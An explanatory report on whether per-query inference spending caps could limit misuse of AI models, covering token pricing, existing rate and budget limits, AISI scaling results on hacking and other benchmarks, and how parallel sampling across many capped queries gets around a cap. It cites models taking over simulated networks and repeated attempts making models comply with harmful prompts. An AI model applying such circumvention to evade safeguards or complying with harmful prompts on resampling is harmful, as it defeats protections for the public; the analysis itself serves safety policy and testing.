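# Limits on inference spending per query, and whether many small queries get around them

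## What is a per-query spending cap, and why might it limit misuse?

A per-query spending cap limits how much computation an AI model may use to answer one request. Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, charge for that computation by the amount of text the model processes, so a cap can be an amount of text or a sum of money. Developers and their customers already use several similar limits, mostly to keep bills predictable.

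A cap might also improve safety. Spending more on inference helps models do better on many hard tasks, including harmful ones such as breaking into a computer network. If a developer limited every query to a small sum, users might not be able to access the most dangerous abilities. That depends on how much a user can achieve with many cheap queries instead of one expensive one.

### How text becomes dollars

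Inference is the running of a trained model to produce output. Models read and write text in short chunks called tokens. *Pricing*, Anthropic's price list for its Claude models, puts a token at about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Each additional token takes more computation, so providers bill by the token. They charge a higher rate for output than for input, which includes the question and any documents, instructions and earlier conversation sent with it.

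Much of the output never reaches the user. Before it answers, a current model usually generates reasoning tokens, in which it breaks the problem down and tries different approaches. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the customer cannot see these tokens but pays for them at the output rate. A problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. OpenAI's sample request has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens and the other 162, or about 120 words, are the visible answer.

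A current price shows what a request of that size costs. Anthropic's most capable generally available model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page. So:

- input: 75 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.0006
- output: 1,186 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.0474

The total is just under five cents, about four of which are for reasoning. For a short question, then, a limit on cost is very nearly a limit on how much the model can reason.

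The price per token also depends on how the customer buys. Anthropic charges half price for batched work that customers can wait for. Input that the provider has recently processed and cached costs $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the ordinary rate. The same dollar cap can therefore allow different amounts of computation, unless the provider counts everything at one standard price.

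The length of one reply is limited by the model's context window, which is the most text the model can take into account at once, including the question, its reasoning and its answer. Leading models now have very large windows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the model of that name, with at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. A request that filled both would cost about $12.50 at Fable 5.2's prices.

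### What counts as one query

Much of the work that people now give to models takes more than a single question and answer. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a web search or a computer command, receiving the result as new input, and continuing until the task is finished. A scaffold is a program that sends many queries to a model, passes results between them and combines the answers. When a customer gives an agent a job, "one query" could mean a single reply inside the loop or the whole loop.

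*Task budgets*, Anthropic's guide to one of its own limits, includes an example that illustrates the difference. A user asks an agent for a security audit of a body of code, which takes three requests. In the first, the model generates 5,000 tokens and calls a tool. In the second, it receives the tool's output and generates 4,000 more, and in the third it writes a report of 6,000. Each request also includes the whole conversation so far, so the input grows from about 20 tokens to 7,800 and then 13,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, without caching, the three requests would cost roughly 20, 22 and 34 cents, or 77 cents in all. A cap of 35 cents on each reply would allow the whole audit, while a cap of 35 cents on the run would stop it partway through the second request.

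The two readings differ much more for larger jobs. In *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides for a Stanford course, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown put the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a cent. He wrote that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked on a problem for seconds, o3 for minutes, the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and today's scaffolds for days or weeks. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work for days and to coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents started and directed by a lead agent.

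Anthropic prices a sample one-hour coding session with an older model, Claude Opus 5, at 70.5 cents. A thousand subagents that each used as much would cost roughly $705 an hour, and one typed instruction could start them all. That is more than 70,000 times the cost of a chatbot reply priced at under a cent, yet people call both a query.

This report uses "query" in the broad sense, to mean one request and all the work done before the model returns a result, whether that is a single reply or a long agent run. A cap means little until the provider has decided which of these it covers.

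### The limits already in use

Providers and customers can choose among limits that differ in what they count and, more importantly for this question, in what restores the allowance once a user has used it up.

| Limit | What it counts | What restores the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output length | Tokens generated in one reply | The next request |
| Reasoning effort | Nothing; it steers how much the model reasons | Not applicable |
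| Task budget | Reasoning, tool calls, tool results and text in one agent loop | The user's next message, less any history still in the context window |
| Session budget | Dollars spent by every agent in one session | A new session |
| Rate limit | Requests and tokens per minute | The passing of time |
| Monthly spending limit | Dollars charged to an organisation or project | A new month |

The first two apply to a single reply. OpenAI offers the maximum output length as a way to manage costs. The limit covers reasoning and visible text together, and a reply that reaches it breaks off, sometimes before any visible text has appeared, so the customer pays for nothing readable. OpenAI therefore advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens, which would cost a dollar at Fable 5.2's output price. Effort settings are not strictly caps, because the number of tokens still depends on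 the problem. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists five for GPT-6.1 Sol, from "low" to "max", which customers use to trade quality against time and tokens.

Anthropic's task budget covers a whole agent loop, but it is advisory. The system inserts a running countdown of the remaining tokens into the conversation, and the model uses it to pace its work and finish with a summary instead of stopping mid-action. Anthropic warns that the model may go over the budget when interrupting a step would do more harm than finishing it. The binding limit is the maximum output length, which applies to each request separately. A follow-up message from the user, such as the guide's example "Continue," starts a new budget.

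The nearest product to an enforced limit in dollars is the session budget on Anthropic's agent platform. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for the platform, Avilla (2026) put a ten-cent cap on an agent asked to survey the market for software-monitoring tools. The platform paused the agent after 14 seconds of work and 11 tool calls, before it had written anything. The bill was 12 cents, because the platform checks the total between requests and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent completed the survey for $1.83, about 18 times the original allowance. A cap of this type can therefore keep a task from getting done. A negotiated discount doesn't allow a customer more usage under the cap, because the platform counts every token at the public list price. Avilla's reason for the cap is purely financial, since an unattended agent has no natural stopping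 point on cost, and without a ceiling "you find out from the invoice". Avilla also notes that the budget covers only one run, and that an organisation needs other limits to bound a day of traffic.

Those other limits apply to accounts. On its highest standard tier, Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows an organisation 2 million output tokens a minute from Claude Opus 5.5, worth $40 at that model's price. It also limits the organisation's total spending to $200,000 a month. At the full rate, output alone would use up that monthly allowance in about three and a half days. The lower tiers are capped at $500 and $1,000 a month, while customers with negotiated terms have no monthly cap. OpenAI's *Rate limits* has similar tiers, from $100 a month for free accounts up to $200,000.

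Customers can set lower limits of their own, again to control the bill. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes monthly ceilings for an organisation or a single project. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* announced similar limits for projects that use Gemini. The network company Cloudflare runs a gateway between applications and model providers, and its *Spend limits* lets an application's owner give each user or agent a separate dollar budget over a chosen period. All three limits lag slightly behind actual spending. Google's lags by about ten minutes, and at Cloudflare a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit.

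Providers limit use to prevent misuse as well as to control costs. Anthropic states that its limits on organisations, including monthly dollar caps, exist "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity", and it holds new accounts to lower limits partly to prevent fraud and abuse. OpenAI lists protection against abuse first among its reasons for rate limits, ahead of fair access and server load. It also advises companies that build products on its models to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, to protect against automated and high-volume misuse. But these limits apply to total use over a period, not to individual queries, and OpenAI's example of abuse is a flood of requests that overloads the service.

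The security literature comes a little closer to a per-query cap. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks from the non-profit OWASP, recommends timeouts for resource-intensive operations and controls that keep any single request from consuming too many resources. It covers harms to the provider or the application's owner: a service crash, an attacker running up the victim's bill ("denial of wallet"), or a rival copying a model by collecting its answers. None of the limits above has the stated purpose of stopping a user from getting dangerous work out of the model by letting it run long enough, so the idea that a per-query dollar cap would guard against dangerous capabilities is best treated as a hypothesis.

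### The argument for a cap

If a per-query spending cap limits misuse, it would solve a problem in safety testing. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could contribute to catastrophic harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each test has an inference budget, which is the tokens, dollars or time the model may use on a task. Brown put the usual budget at under $100 and pointed out that a determined state could easily spend $10 million. A model that fails at a dangerous task with $100 might succeed with $10 million, and developers would not learn this from the test.

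One response is to test with more money, or to extrapolate from cheap tests to expensive use, as Brown recommended. Neither is easy. Brown argued that if a model can work on something for months, the only sure way to learn what it will do after a month is to run it for a month. A cap instead limits users to the amount spent in testing, so if the developer tests with $100 per query, users cannot spend more than $100 per query either.

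Let A(b) be the best result anyone could get from the model on some dangerous task by spending b dollars, and let T be the level of ability that would be dangerous.

1. Testers spend B dollars on the task and establish that A(B) is below T.
2. A smaller budget never buys a better best result, so A(b) is at most A(B) whenever b is at most B.
3. No user can spend more than B on the task.

It follows that no user reaches T. If the premises hold, the limited test is sufficient because it covers every use that can occur. What the model could do for $10 million would not matter, because no user could run it at that level of spending.

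The second premise is close to true by definition, because a user with more money can always leave some of it unspent. The first requires a lot from testers. A(B) is the best that anyone could do with B dollars, so a test will underestimate it if the scaffold is clumsy or the model refuses the task. But this problem is common in safety testing, and it arises with or without a cap.

A cap would also be practical, because providers already count every token and would need little new machinery. They also wouldn't have to judge what a user intends. The safeguards on Fable 5.2 flag queries about biology or cybersecurity and route many of them to less capable models, and Anthropic has had to revise the biology safeguards on an earlier version because they caught too much legitimate work. A spending cap would apply the same limit to a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, and a cap of $100 per agent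 run would be far above the cost of the 77-cent audit or the $1.83 market survey. The burden would fall on customers with very large jobs, to whom Anthropic advertises days of work and a thousand subagents. A cap would also not restrict open-weight models, because anyone can run their published parameters without the developer's limits.

The third premise remains, and a per-query cap alone does not establish it. The cap limits the cost of each query to B but does not limit the number of queries, so a user who sends n queries towards the same task can spend up to n × B. Under a $100 cap, a user could spend the $10 million in Brown's example across 100,000 queries.

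Docker, a company that makes tools for running software, lets users set a dollar budget for their agents. The budget covers a whole session because, as Docker's *Budget* explains, a sum that "you could re-spend on every message would not be a ceiling at all". All subagents share the same budget, since a run could otherwise multiply its spending by starting more of them. However, each new session gets a new budget.

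Docker's point is indisputably true of money, but ability may not add up the same way. A hundred one-dollar queries cost the same as one hundred-dollar query, yet they may not achieve as much. If a hard task requires one long, unbroken effort, a cap restricts users far more than the arithmetic suggests. It restricts them very little if the task can be split into small queries and the results combined without much loss. The safety argument assumes that limiting each query also limits the whole task.

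## How much more can a model do when more is spent on it?

A per-query cap matters only where a larger budget would have helped. If a model did as well on a task with $1 as with $10,000, a $100 cap would neither protect nor inconvenience anyone. How much a cap limits a model depends on how steeply success rises with spending, which varies a great deal between kinds of work.

### How to read a performance curve

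A performance curve plots success on a set of tasks against the inference budget spent on each attempt. Testers do not need a separate experiment for every budget. They give each attempt a large budget and note how many tokens the model had used when it first reached a right answer. The height of the curve at a budget of b tokens is then:

S(b) = (attempts that succeeded within b tokens) / (all attempts)

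Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts succeed within a million tokens, and another 15 succeed between one million and ten million. The curve is then at 20% at one million tokens and 35% at ten million. It can never fall, because an attempt that has succeeded stays in the count. The low end is only approximate, because a model that has to finish within a million tokens may use them more efficiently than one allowed ten million. The curve can therefore understate what a model would do under a tight limit.

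The budget usually goes on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the budget instead of adding to it: one million tokens, ten million, a hundred million. This suits the way success tends to rise. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results on hacking tasks with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula, with k for the gain per doubling:

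S(b) ≈ S(b₀) + k × log₂(b / b₀)

AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points (this is k). Adding 5.4 points takes 2 million extra tokens when the model starts from 2 million, but 25 million extra when it starts from 25 million. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis it would rise steeply and then seem to level off, and a reader might conclude that the model had nearly stopped improving.

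By the same arithmetic, halving a cap in this example lowers the success rate by 5.4 points, and dividing the cap by ten lowers it by 18, whatever the original cap. A cap therefore has to be far below what users would otherwise spend to make much difference. This rule is only a rough fit, and it must eventually break down because success cannot exceed 100%.

A plateau is the budget beyond which more spending no longer improves results. Real curves seldom go perfectly flat, so testers need a threshold. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study from June, looked at the last doubling before the largest budget B and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

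g = (S(B) − S(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They treated growth below one percentage point per tenfold increase as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, that means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

A curve can flatten because the model can't do the rest of the task or because it has little left to gain. On a simulated attack on a company network, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low level, apparently because it couldn't do the later steps. Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts.

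### Seven benchmarks, with up to 100 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues studied twelve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six of them, three successive releases from each company, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The results for two hacking benchmarks came from earlier AISI tests, with ten models on one and five on the other. All twelve are now behind the state of the art, but the study is valuable because it tested several generations with the same set-up.

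The budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning. No model in the study could hold that much in its context window, and the smallest window was 200,000 tokens. The scaffold therefore used compaction, in which the model replaced its earlier work with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Models could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit another, up to 999 times. A separate model ended the attempt if three answers in a row were equivalent.

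Each of the six models made ten attempts at every task in the five main benchmarks, nearly 24,000 attempts in all. In half of these attempts, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned. In the other half, it received only an acknowledgement. The hacking tests used five attempts per task, and the model received feedback on whether it had succeeded.

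The table compares the largest budget in the study with the largest testers usually allow on each benchmark. Gains are averaged over models and both kinds of feedback, and are in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Gain | Where the curves flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Nowhere; all six models still rising |
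| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed, with no clear pattern by model |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Early for the two oldest models; later ones mostly still rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Past the usual budget for every model, but before 5 million for most |
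| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Within the usual budget for all six |
| Capture-the-flag tasks (71 short hacking exercises) | No single figure | 50 million | Not reported | Nowhere; all ten models still rising |
| The Last Ones (a 32-step network attack) | No single figure | 100 million | Not reported | Three of five models still rising |

The extra tokens produced only small gains on the two software benchmarks because testers already allow a lot on both. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that a tenfold increase from 1 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. The effect of a cap likewise depends on where it is set. On TerminalBench, a cap of 1 million tokens would clearly reduce performance. A cap of 10 million would reduce it by an unknown amount, since every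 curve was still rising at that point. On HealthBench, where more tokens hardly helped, even 16,000 would be enough.

The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.7 points, with a spread of 11.0. The study used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so each was worth 8.3 points and the average gain was about 1.4 extra problems. The result on Humanity's Last Exam had a similar spread but is more reliable because it was based on a hundred questions.

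Larger budgets helped partly by giving models more chances to be right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. A user asking an open question has no answer key, so the figures without feedback are closer to ordinary use. Even these are somewhat high, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, including one the model later abandoned. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Hacking is different because an attacker usually learns immediately whether a password works.

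Most failed attempts did not run out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, when models received feedback, 31% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer and only 0.3% because it had used up the budget. TerminalBench was the main exception, where the corresponding figures were 21% and 13%. Many of the plateaus therefore mark the point where a model stopped producing new answers under one simple scaffold, and a better scaffold might have helped it produce more. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound for this reason.

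### Newer models gain more from a larger budget

Newer models reached higher success at the largest budgets on nearly every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model beats every older one and 0 if release date makes no difference. It was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.87 for both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.73 for Humanity's Last Exam, 0.41 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 for HealthBench. Most benchmarks had only six models, so the exact values mean little, but the direction is consistent.

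The study separated three reasons a newer model could have a higher curve. It could solve harder tasks, succeed more often on tasks within its range, or need fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They also succeeded more consistently on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on four benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. So the progress came mostly from doing work that older models could not do, or did unreliably, and less from saving tokens on the same work.

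AISI also expressed the difference in hours of human work. It estimated each model's time horizon, the length of hacking task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the strongest models in the analysis. The proportional gains were similar, about sixfold and sevenfold, but the strongest models gained about 12 hours and the other model a little over three.

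AISI also found that, among models from the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A cap fixed at 2.5 million tokens would have hidden much of that progress from users. Models would still have improved under the cap, because newer ones also began to succeed at smaller budgets. However, on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

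Longer tasks need more tokens even when everything goes well. AISI took 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks and found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. Tasks that would take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and week-long tasks needed billions. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

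In these two fields, a cap on tokens per query roughly caps the length of job a model can finish in one query. The scatter around the trend is wide, and AISI expects the minimum to change as models become more efficient. AISI has not tested the relationship in other fields.

### What the tokens cost

In AISI's March 2026 hacking tests, attempts had a limit of 50 million tokens (about 38 million words) and cost about $10 on average. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No attempt reached $60, so all of these late successes would have fit under a $100 cap. Irregular limited its attempts to 1,000 turns (steps in the agent's loop) and paid under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest.

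The price is low because most of the tokens are cached input, the earlier conversation that an agent rereads at every step. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra used 37.4 million tokens on 50 physics problems, of which 33.6 million were cached input and 0.9 million were output.

Irregular also proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It is high with a very small budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes into prolonging attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on their difficult tasks. A user who wants results at the lowest average cost would stop each attempt near the budget where cost per success is lowest anyway, so a cap above that point would restrict them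 little.

Prices also differ so much between models that a token limit and a dollar limit can have different effects. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open-weight models, it cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, $100 buys about 118 million tokens from Opus and 8.4 billion from DeepSeek, although a token from a weaker model may achieve less.

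The same problem arises when comparing models from one company. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* argued that single benchmark scores obscure trends in ability and safety, and proposed comparing models by their performance curves instead. The unit on the axis matters too, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 show. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on three coding tests while using fewer tokens. Since more tokens never lower a performance curve, GPT-5.5 must also be ahead when both models use the same number. But GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, which SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip and AI industries, put at twice the price of GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.5 needs 60% as many tokens for a job, the job costs 20% more. If it needs 40% as many, the job costs 20% less. A lead at equal tokens can therefore shrink or disappear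 at equal dollars, which is the comparison that matters for a dollar cap.

### Which results would a cap have stopped?

Several results from the second half of 2026 come with a price, and the prices differ by a factor of more than 40,000.

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. They set no limit on spending. GPT-6 Astra, which had access to the web and could write and run code, solved 49 of them for a total of $116.28, or $2.33 a problem. The problems were well-defined calculations with checkable answers. More open-ended work costs more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on complete physics research tasks, the same model at its highest effort setting cost a median of $15.24 per task and an average of $26.91, and 95% of its runs cost less than about $91.

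Breaking into a well-defended network cost still more. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

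An attack on a real company could cost more than this. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, AISI did not try to find the cheapest method, and it noted that a better scaffold or a human guide could improve the results.

In the most expensive example, Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cut the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000.

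The same model also improved the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, for about the same price. The first runs ended with a statement that there was nothing to find, so money alone was not enough. A researcher had to tell the model repeatedly to aim for something new before it produced a billion tokens of output and the improved attack.

The table shows what a cap on a whole agent run would have done in each case, assuming that users could not combine queries.

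| Work | Reported cost | $1 cap | $100 cap | $10,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculation | $2.33 on average | Stops a typical run | Allows a typical run | Allows it |
| Physics research task | Median $15.24 | Stops most runs | Allows over 95% | Allows nearly all |
| AISI hacking exercise | About $10 on average, under $60 at most | Stops a typical run | Allows all | Allows all |
| Taking over Zero Energy | Median $168, fastest run about $50 | Stops it | Stops at least half the runs | Allows a typical run |
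| Attack on HAWK | About $100,000 | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

A $1 cap would block nearly all of these results, but it would also block the $1.83 market survey that Avilla's agent completed. A $10,000 cap would inconvenience almost nobody, but of these results it would block only the HAWK attack. The $100 cap is the most interesting because Brown put the usual safety-test budget just below $100. It would allow every one of AISI's hacking exercises, and whether it blocked Zero Energy would depend on luck.

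All of this assumes that the cap covers the whole run. A cap on each reply would restrict far less. GPT-6 Astra's physics research runs averaged 108 steps and $26.91, or about 25 cents a step, so even a $1 cap per reply would not affect the average step. A $100 cap per reply would never take effect, since even a request that fills a million-token context window costs far less.

The table may also make the cap look more effective than it is, because it treats the reported cost of each result as the cost required, when it is only an upper limit. Anthropic spent $100,000 to find the weakness in HAWK, but $10,000 might have been enough. Breaking into Zero Energy cost well under half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra.

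A cap of $100 per query also doesn't keep a determined user out of Zero Energy, even if nothing carries over from one query to the next. At least one of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs cost less than $100. If the true rate is one in twelve, a user would succeed after about twelve queries on average, for at most $1,200. That is roughly seven times the median cost without a cap, but still a small sum for a serious attacker.

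The HAWK attack cost a thousand times the cap, so it seems harder to reproduce through this kind of repetition, but the work was already divided among several agents. They worked in parallel and exchanged messages, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The work cost about $1,700 an hour, compared with $11 an hour for the median Zero Energy run. Part of that gap may come from the price of the model, but much of it is probably due to the number of agents. One agent found the key idea but rejected it as infeasible, and another took it up and made it work.

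## When is asking many times as good as one long attempt?

The simplest way to spend more than a per-query cap allows is parallel sampling, which means sending the same task many times and keeping an answer that works. The attempts can all run at once because none depends on another's output. Parallel sampling works only if a single capped attempt has some chance of success and the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

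### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. So:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a 95% chance of success, (1 − p)^k has to fall to 5%, which takes k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) attempts. When p is small, that is about 3/p.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost of the 95% chance at $1 per attempt |
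|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | $29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | $299 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | $29,956 |
| 0 | No number suffices | No number suffices | Not applicable |

A user who stops at the first success usually pays less. The average number of attempts is 1/p, so a task with a 1% chance of success per attempt costs about $100 on average under a $1 cap. The cap makes success more expensive in the first three rows and prevents it only in the last.

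Testers cannot easily tell the last row from a very small p. If each attempt at a task had a 0.03% chance of success, 10,000 attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. Even after that many failures, the task might still be solvable for $10,000 at $1 per attempt.

### How a cap can lower the chance itself

The formula treats p as fixed, but a cap can reduce it by cutting each attempt short. If p(b) is the chance that an attempt with budget b succeeds, a user with n × b dollars can make n attempts, with a 1 − (1 − p(b))^n chance of success, or one long attempt, with a p(nb) chance. When these chances are small, the n attempts give about n × p(b), so splitting the money is worse if the chance of success rises more than in proportion to the budget. If a task needs at least $5 of unbroken work, every attempt under a $1 cap will fail, however many the user makes.

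Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, constructed tasks of this kind. In the simplest, a model sees a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains and has to say which of two end points is on the same chain as a given starting point. They analysed a simplified model of reasoning in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. For chains of length L, L − 1 steps always give the right answer, while (L − 2)/2 steps or fewer do no better than chance, so voting over many attempts that short doesn't help. Experiments with real reasoning models showed a similar threshold, below which voting over many short attempts was ineffective.

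Their second task has a series of forks, and a simplified version shows how quickly the number of attempts needed can grow. Suppose a route has ten forks, each with a short path and one twice as long, both leading to the next fork. A solver that cannot tell the two paths apart, and has only enough budget for the short ones, must guess right ten times in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, so it would need about 3,070 attempts for a 95% chance of getting through. With twice the budget, one attempt always gets through. With twenty forks, a solver on the smaller budget would need about 3.1 million attempts for the same 95% chance.

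Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the number of short attempts needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of forks. They also found that longer reasoning had a large advantage in a small model trained for the task and in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The tasks were artificial puzzles chosen because short attempts do badly on them, so the results prove that such tasks exist but don't show how common they are. The result also assumes that no attempt can use information from another.

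### What thousands of attempts achieved

On many ordinary tasks, short attempts have a useful chance of success. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open-weight DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Each DeepSeek attempt cost 0.72 cents, so 250 attempts cost $1.80 per fault. A cap of one cent per agent run would not have affected the average attempt, and 250 attempts would still have solved 56%.

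Many attempts with a cheap model could also cost less than one with a better model. Five DeepSeek attempts at each fault solved 29.6% of them for $10.80 in total. A single attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

Very weak models sometimes gained the most. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming competition problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But eight Pythia models solved none even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data had less code. These models are now far behind the state of the art. Later work on the same data explains why the gains continue for so long and why they slow down.

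### Why the hardest tasks take so many attempts

How much repetition helps depends on how success rates vary across tasks, not just on their average. In AISI's example, the success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to perhaps 30% with 50 million. The larger budget would also allow 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If every task has a 5% chance of success per attempt, 25 attempts would raise the success rate to 72%, far above the single long attempt. But if the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others, the rate would stay at 5%.

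Real tasks fall between these extremes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the 2024 data for a Llama model whose success rate on maths problems averaged 27% per attempt. If its chance were 27% on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Calculated from its measured success rate on each problem, the figure was only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Adding a second model may not help much, since models tend to get stuck on the same problems. The success rates of this Llama model and a Gemma model had a correlation of 0.80 across the problems.

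Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what this does to the average. For any one task, the chance of failure falls exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Suppose, however, that tasks differ and their values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

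Ten attempts leave about 9% of tasks unsolved, and a hundred leave about 1%. If every task had a 50% chance of success per attempt, which is the same average, ten attempts would leave 0.1%. When tasks vary in difficulty, the easy ones are solved early, and the remaining failures are mostly tasks with a very small chance of success per attempt.

The formula 1/(k + 1) is close to a power law, in which multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor always divides the failure rate by another fixed factor. More generally, if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), average failure eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). The even spread has b = 1, so halving the failure rate takes twice as many attempts. If more tasks are very hard and b = 0.5, it takes four times as many.

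Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia models' attempts at 128 maths problems and in repeated attempts to make several leading models comply with 159 harmful prompts. Success on each problem or prompt improved exponentially with more attempts, but the average followed a power law. One Llama model was an exception because it complied with every harmful prompt within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no group of very hard prompts to slow the average down.

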